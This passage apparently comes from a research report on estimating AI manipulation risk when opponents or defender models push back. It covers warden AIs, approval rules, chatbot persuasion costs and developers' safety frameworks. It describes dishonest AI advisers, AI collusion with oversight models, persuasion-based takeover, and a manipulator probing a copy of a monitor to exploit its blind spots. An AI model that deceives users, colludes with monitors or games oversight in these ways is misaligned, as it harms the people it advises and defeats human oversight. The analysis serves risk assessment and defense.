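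A second signature therefore removes most of the attacker's advantage in choosing its target, even without a defender that can outargue the attacker. The protection depends on the two officials forming their views separately. If both rely on the same assistant, or one trusts the other, the risk rises back towards 63%.

### Tools that few people use

If AI systems take over more of the work of building software, capable defenders may soon be plentiful. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers tools that help people work out what is true, and argues that the obstacles to them are changing. A few years ago the models were too weak. Now many useful tools are possible, but nobody has put in the effort to develop them. As AI does more of that development, anyone willing to pay for enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. The remaining obstacles will be getting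 people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools are accurate on questions where nobody can easily check the answers.

Capable models may also help manipulators if they let computing power replace the editorial judgment and expertise now needed to build a good misinformation tracker. Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of that judgment and expertise. Computing power is spread more evenly between responsible and irresponsible builders. Someone with an agenda could build what looks like a neutral adviser, and if it won people's trust early, it could keep recommending itself and disparaging its rivals. Forethought calls this trust lock-in, and notes that an honest but mediocre tool could become just as hard to replace.

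A defender's adoption can matter more than its quality. The warden cut dishonest advisers' success by about 54%. If a fifth of the people who needed it used it, and it worked as well for them, the advisers' overall success would fall by about 11%. A defender half as effective but used by four fifths of those people would cut it by twice as much. The difference may be larger in practice, because the people who install a defender are likely to be already wary.

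Forethought's case is a forecast, and it applies to some defensive tools better than others. Users can learn whether to trust a forecasting tool from its record, because events show whether it was right. Warnings about manipulation can rarely be checked this way, since a user who heeds one may never learn whether the adviser was dishonest. Developers who train a defensive model on what users find helpful could end up with one that is good at sounding right, which is a fault it is meant to guard against in other models.

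Some remedies don't require building the best tool. Forethought recommends putting early versions into use to build familiarity, partly because some tool will have the advantage of being first, and cautious developers who hold back leave that advantage to others. It also favors systems that outsiders can inspect, so that people can use the record to settle disputes about which adviser deserves trust. Organisations with good incentives but little money could publish tests of everyone's tools, which would cost less than building their own. A test of a defender model could measure how often it catches manipulation that the testers planted and how often it warns against honest advice.

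## Putting opposition into a risk estimate

Anyone who estimates manipulation risk has to assume something about opposition. Assessors can treat influence as uncontested by relying on tests in which only the persuader speaks, or they can count on somebody to resist. They can also set a threshold without mentioning whether anyone argues back. AI developers' published frameworks take all three approaches, sometimes within one document, and do not quantify the opposition.

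### What published assessments assume

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", so that one could reasonably expect severe additional harm. Google calls this level exploratory.

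The definition does not mention opposition. Expected harm would be lower if targets also heard good replies, but Google does not explain whether assessors should allow for that. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. Defenders in that world would not have generative AI either, so it is unclear how much a defender model should lower the estimate.

Google does count on opposition when it decides how well to protect such a model from theft. It recommends fairly modest security, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and partly because of "the viability of social defenses against large-scale misuse". Google doesn't describe these defenses or cite any measurement of them. The second reason also applies only to large-scale misuse, not to a campaign aimed at a handful of officials.

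In the company's own tests, meanwhile, nobody argues against the AI. Google DeepMind (2026), the company's AI laboratory, randomly assigns participants to an AI explicitly told to steer them, an AI without that explicit instruction, or a version with no AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports results from this design, with flip cards as the non-AI version. On health questions, the AI explicitly told to steer people reversed their beliefs more often than the other AI or the cards did. Comparing the AI with the cards shows how much it adds to ordinary reading material.

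Google's manipulation level covers people who misuse a model. An AI that persuades for its own ends would come under a separate level for stealth, which Google defines partly as the ability to get around basic oversight. That definition includes an opponent but doesn't mention persuasion.

OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk category. At the category's highest level, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model's content could "convince almost anyone". OpenAI dropped the category in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), explaining that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". By leaving much of the defense to society, OpenAI treated the field as contested, but it didn't estimate how well society would manage. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that the company might now see persuasion as a societal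 and regulatory issue.

OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI didn't explain which of these criteria persuasion fails. Opposition matters most to the last criterion, because a shift in public opinion that fades and that rivals can reverse is neither immediate nor impossible to remedy. A single official's irreversible decision could be both. Thezvi objects more generally to defending only against dangers that someone can lay out in detail. The framework still covers persuasion of individuals in one place, where OpenAI lists research on models that can carry out long operations, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving an attacker access.

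OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, brings back harmful manipulation as a risk. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but has not yet done so for manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it. Here too manipulators face opposition, in this case from OpenAI itself, but the company can't monitor a persuader who runs an open model elsewhere.

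These positions may change. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks, but it was rewriting the framework by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In October it revised the Model Spec, its guide to how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new version says models should help users make their own decisions, though OpenAI admits that current models do not fully follow it. Such rules limit how a model persuades people but do not provide anyone to argue against it.

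The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review published by the British government, lists influence and manipulation among the risks from malicious use, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the review's experimental finding that AI-generated content persuades as well as human writing. Such experiments are normally uncontested, whereas real campaigns faced whatever opposition existed at the time. The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026) reports that the review found limited evidence of malicious actors using AI to manipulate people. This could mean that opposition works or that few people have tried.

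Arguments that an AI could seize power through persuasion differ in the same way. OpenAI's old top level for persuasion could almost serve as a premise for such an argument, since a model that could convince almost anyone would need few other means of taking power. The level's wording doesn't specify whether the target hears from anyone else. The LessWrong post about a misled politician allows for opposition, but predicts that the second AI will be absent or will collude with the first. Otto and SammyDMartin ask whether defensive AI could stop a takeover, and rate the balance between offense and defense in persuasion as unclear.

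### What it costs to get a hearing

To put a number on the risk, an assessor has to turn a laboratory effect into an estimate of how many people would be persuaded. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) does this by splitting persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Laboratory tests usually measure only acceptance, because researchers pay people to listen.

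Their two survey experiments, with about 10,400 people, found older Claude models about as persuasive as human advocates on video. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 points, and about 5 points remained after five weeks. They then estimated the cost of reaching people:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / lasting effect

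For chatbots, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms, with and without a $1 reward for a conversation, and calculated the price of recruiting through Prolific. For ordinary campaigning, they used the price of unskippable YouTube advertisements.

| How the message reaches people | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
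| Chatbot, through an advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the journal version puts the cost of chatbot persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter. A "persuaded voter" means one more person who supports the policy, since nobody measured votes.

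The arithmetic is right, but the ranking depends on assumptions about how much of each effect survives in practice. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's survey effect would survive in real advertising. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used 1%, partly because experts tend to overestimate persuasion, and assumed that the chatbot's effect would survive in full. They acknowledge that both choices could favor the chatbot.

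At the median answer, the advertisement would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter. It only has to keep a little over 2% of its survey effect to be cheaper than every chatbot method. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their survey effect, they would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. The 2024 American election experiment implies similar costs, because a third of its largest shift (2.1 points) is also 0.7 points.

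Other corrections lower the chatbot's cost. The 2026 benchmark of newer models found a 20-point effect on the same tuition question. If that effect faded at the same rate, nearly 8 points would last, and the cost would fall to between about $31 and $48.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that chatbots are harder to scale up. Recruiting all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users would persuade about 5,500 voters. But the gap is smaller in their other estimates. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000, while showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000, so the two persuade nearly the same share of the people they reach. The Meta figure is probably too high, because people respond more readily to a university's advertisement than to a campaign's, and the YouTube figure again assumes that only 1% of the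 effect survives.

Running the model made up little of the chatbot's cost, at about 5 cents per conversation. Nearly all the rest went on recruiting people to talk to it, so cheaper models would make little difference to a campaign that has to recruit its audience. A company whose assistant people already use doesn't have that expense, so with the same 5-point effect it would pay $1 per persuaded voter.

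The estimates leave out opposition because they are marginal. If rivals win back half of those voters, the cost of a net gain doubles to between $96 and $148 per voter. If they win back all of them, no amount of spending produces a net gain. Rivals face similar prices, so using chatbots to undo a gain of 10,000 voters would cost them between about $480,000 and $740,000.

### A mass-opinion case

The additive formula for the net shift combines both campaigns in one estimate. The table applies it to an AI that moves opinion by 10 points, reaches 20% of the population and has a third of its effect left when people decide. It shows how different opponents would change the AI's net shift, assuming each is as persuasive as the AI.

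| Opponent | Calculation | Net shift towards the AI's side (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × 0.2 × ⅓ | 0.67 |
| Half the reach | (10 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.1) × ⅓ | 0.33 |
| The same reach | (10 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.2) × ⅓ | 0 |
| Half the reach, but speaks just before the decision | 10 × 0.2 × ⅓ − 10 × 0.1 | −0.33 |

In the last row, the AI's effect has faded and the opponent's has not, so a smaller campaign wins by speaking last.

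As a rough guide, a point of opinion can be treated as a point of vote share. A side on 49.5% would then win with a shift of 0.67 points and lose with a shift of 0.33. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that no opponent appears, which gives the larger shift, and a 70% chance of one with half the reach, which gives the smaller. The average shift is 0.43 points, just too small to win. Reporting only that average would hide the 30% chance that the side wins.

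The zero in the third row is also inexact. If each side's true effect could be anywhere from 8 to 12 points, the net shift could be up to 0.27 points either way. An assessor would do better to report that range, along with the 0.67-point shift that would follow if the opponent dropped out.

The 20% reach is the most doubtful number in the formula. In the recruitment test with a $1 reward, reach was under 1%, and at that rate the shift would be about 0.03 points even without an opponent. A reach of 20% is plausible mainly for an assistant that people already use, and opponents would have trouble matching that reach.

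### Five people with the same decision

When five people make the decision, the assessor needs to estimate the chance that enough of them give in, and an average shift in opinion is of little use for this. As a rough guide, dishonest advisers in the warden experiment succeeded in 65.4% of conversations without a warden and 30.4% with one.

Suppose a dishonest AI advises five officials separately, and whether it persuades one has no bearing on whether it persuades the others. If its chance of persuading each official is p, its chance of persuading all five is p⁵, and its chance of persuading at least one is 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

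| The manipulator needs | Without wardens | With wardens |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 12% | 0.3% |
| A majority of three or more | 77% | 17% |
| Any one of them | 99.5% | 84% |

The same warden therefore gives excellent protection or very little, depending on the rule for approval. If any one official can open the door, the manipulator has five attempts and needs only one to succeed. A single official with no warden, at 65%, would be safer than five officials who have wardens but can each act alone. As in the case of the 100 officials, requiring a second signature would help more than a somewhat better warden.

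The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and some would have chosen the adviser's option anyway, so these rates overstate the adviser's influence. But each participant had only one short conversation, whereas a manipulator inside an office could try again the following week.

### When everyone has the same blind spot

Independence is the least safe assumption in the table. If all five officials use the same warden, an argument that gets past it for one official will probably get past it for the other four.

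Imagine that the warden is useless against one kind of manipulation, which makes up a fifth of all cases. In those cases each official gives in 65.4% of the time, as if there were no warden. For the overall rate to stay at 30.4%, the rate in the other cases must be about 21.7%. The chance that all five give in is then:

0.2 × 0.654⁵ + 0.8 × 0.217⁵ ≈ 2.4%

That is about nine times the 0.3% expected under independence, although the warden's average performance hasn't changed. The chance that at least one gives in drops from 84% to 76%, because the failures now come in clusters. Shared blind spots therefore do the most damage when a safeguard relies on several people having to agree.

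The calculation assumes that the manipulator finds the blind spot by chance one time in five. A manipulator who can test arguments on a copy of the warden would exploit the blind spot every time, and the figures for the officials would return to 12% and 99.5%.

The experiment's hiring scenario is a possible example. The warden cut the dishonest adviser's success by only 19 points there, about half as much as in the other three scenarios. If all five members of a hiring panel used the warden, each member's chance of giving in might be nearer 46% than 30%. At 46%, the chance of persuading all five would be about 2%. The hiring result was not statistically significant, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests measuring a defender's performance separately for each kind of decision, not as a single average.

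Defences can fail together because of people as well as software. Officials read the same briefing, defer to the same senior colleague and trust the same newspaper. OpenAI lists "colluding with oversight models" among the ways a model might undermine its safeguards, and such collusion could deliberately cause two defences to fail together.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can turn opposition into numbers by answering six questions about the particular decision at risk.

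| Question | What the answer supplies | Where the number could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Who opposes? | The chance that any opponent acts | Past decisions of the same kind, and how often anyone objected |
| Do they know? | The share of manipulation that somebody notices | Planted manipulation, and how much of it defenders flag |
| Do they reach the same people? | The share of the persuader's audience that hears the reply | Surveys, message logs, and tests in which hearing the reply takes effort |
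| How soon? | The gap between claim, reply and decision | Past incidents, and timed exercises |
| How strongly? | The reply's effect on people who have heard the persuader | An experiment with four groups |
| Could they fail together? | How often one defence misses what another missed | The same manipulation put to several defenders |

Each step in an opponent's response depends on the one before, so the estimates multiply. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an opponent exists and a 50% chance that it finds out in time, and that its reply reaches half as many people with 80% of the persuader's effect. Together these give 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 16%. Opposition of this kind would reduce the average shift in the mass-opinion case from 0.67 points to 0.56. Each estimate must assume that the earlier steps have happened, so an assessor should check that the 50% is the chance that an opponent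 finds out in time if it exists.

An assessor can estimate the chance that an opponent exists better from records than from experiments. For planning applications or procurement contracts, they can count how many past cases drew an objection, and from whom. Including cases where nobody had a reason to object would make the estimate too low, so this method works best for decisions in which someone clearly stood to lose.

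A rival has to notice a manipulation campaign before replying to it, and evaluators can plant examples to test whether it does. The target may also discover the manipulator's aim. Smith and colleagues asked participants to rate the AI's advice before and after revealing its hidden incentive. The change in ratings estimates the effect of exposing the manipulation after the conversation.

A good test of reach would let people choose whether to hear the reply. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made decisions with advice from a company's AI and sometimes also a personal AI. In some rounds they had to type a code of four to ten characters within a few seconds to get the personal AI's recommendation. This let the researchers distinguish people who wanted a second opinion from those who got one. In later rounds they varied whether the personal AI was available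 and whether the company's AI counteracted its advice. A version with a dishonest company AI would show how much protection remains when getting a second opinion takes some effort.

An organisation could measure the speed of correction by running a drill. It would plant a harmless false claim among staff who had agreed to take part, and time how long it took someone to issue a correction. The assessor would then compare that delay with the time left before a typical decision.

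Measuring the strength of a reply takes four randomly assigned groups. One hears only the persuader, one only the opponent, one both and one neither. If their final averages are 60, 42, 55 and 50, respectively, the persuader's separate effect is +10 and the opponent's is −8. Subtraction therefore predicts an average of 52 for the group that hears both. Its actual average is 55, so subtraction overstates the opposition by 3 points.

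Such an experiment would need to be large. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points and each group has 1,000 people, the estimate of that 3-point gap has a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take nearly 14,000 people in total, unless the researchers also ask for opinions beforehand to reduce the noise.

The outcome measured should be a real change in people, ideally in what they do. Chen and colleagues criticise an OpenAI assessment for relying on people's ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, because such ratings rarely match the message's actual effect. Stated views can also mislead. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) asked participants to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, and neither ChatGPT's advice nor another person's changed how they split it. An AI did raise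 donations in the contest with professional canvassers, so the result may depend on how hard the adviser pushes.

Testing defenders on the same manipulative conversations shows whether they fail on the same ones. If two defenders each miss 30% and their mistakes are unrelated, about 9% of the conversations will get past both. If 20% get past both, the second defender adds much less than you would expect from its own score. The same comparison works for a model and a human reviewer, or for two human reviewers who have read the same briefing.

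Some of these numbers will be guesses, and a cautious assessor should guess high for the model's ability to manipulate and low for the strength of the defence. OpenAI treats a single test of a model's capability as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. A single test of a defence is closer to an upper bound, since people get used to warnings and manipulators learn to avoid them.

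The answers also go out of date at different speeds. Google reassesses a model mainly when a more capable version appears. But opposition can weaken while the model stays the same, for example when a local newspaper closes, a platform stops paying fact-checkers or a whole department switches to one assistant. Google also reviews its framework at least once a year and updates its assessments when monitoring turns up incidents. These steps may catch such changes, but only after somebody has exploited them.
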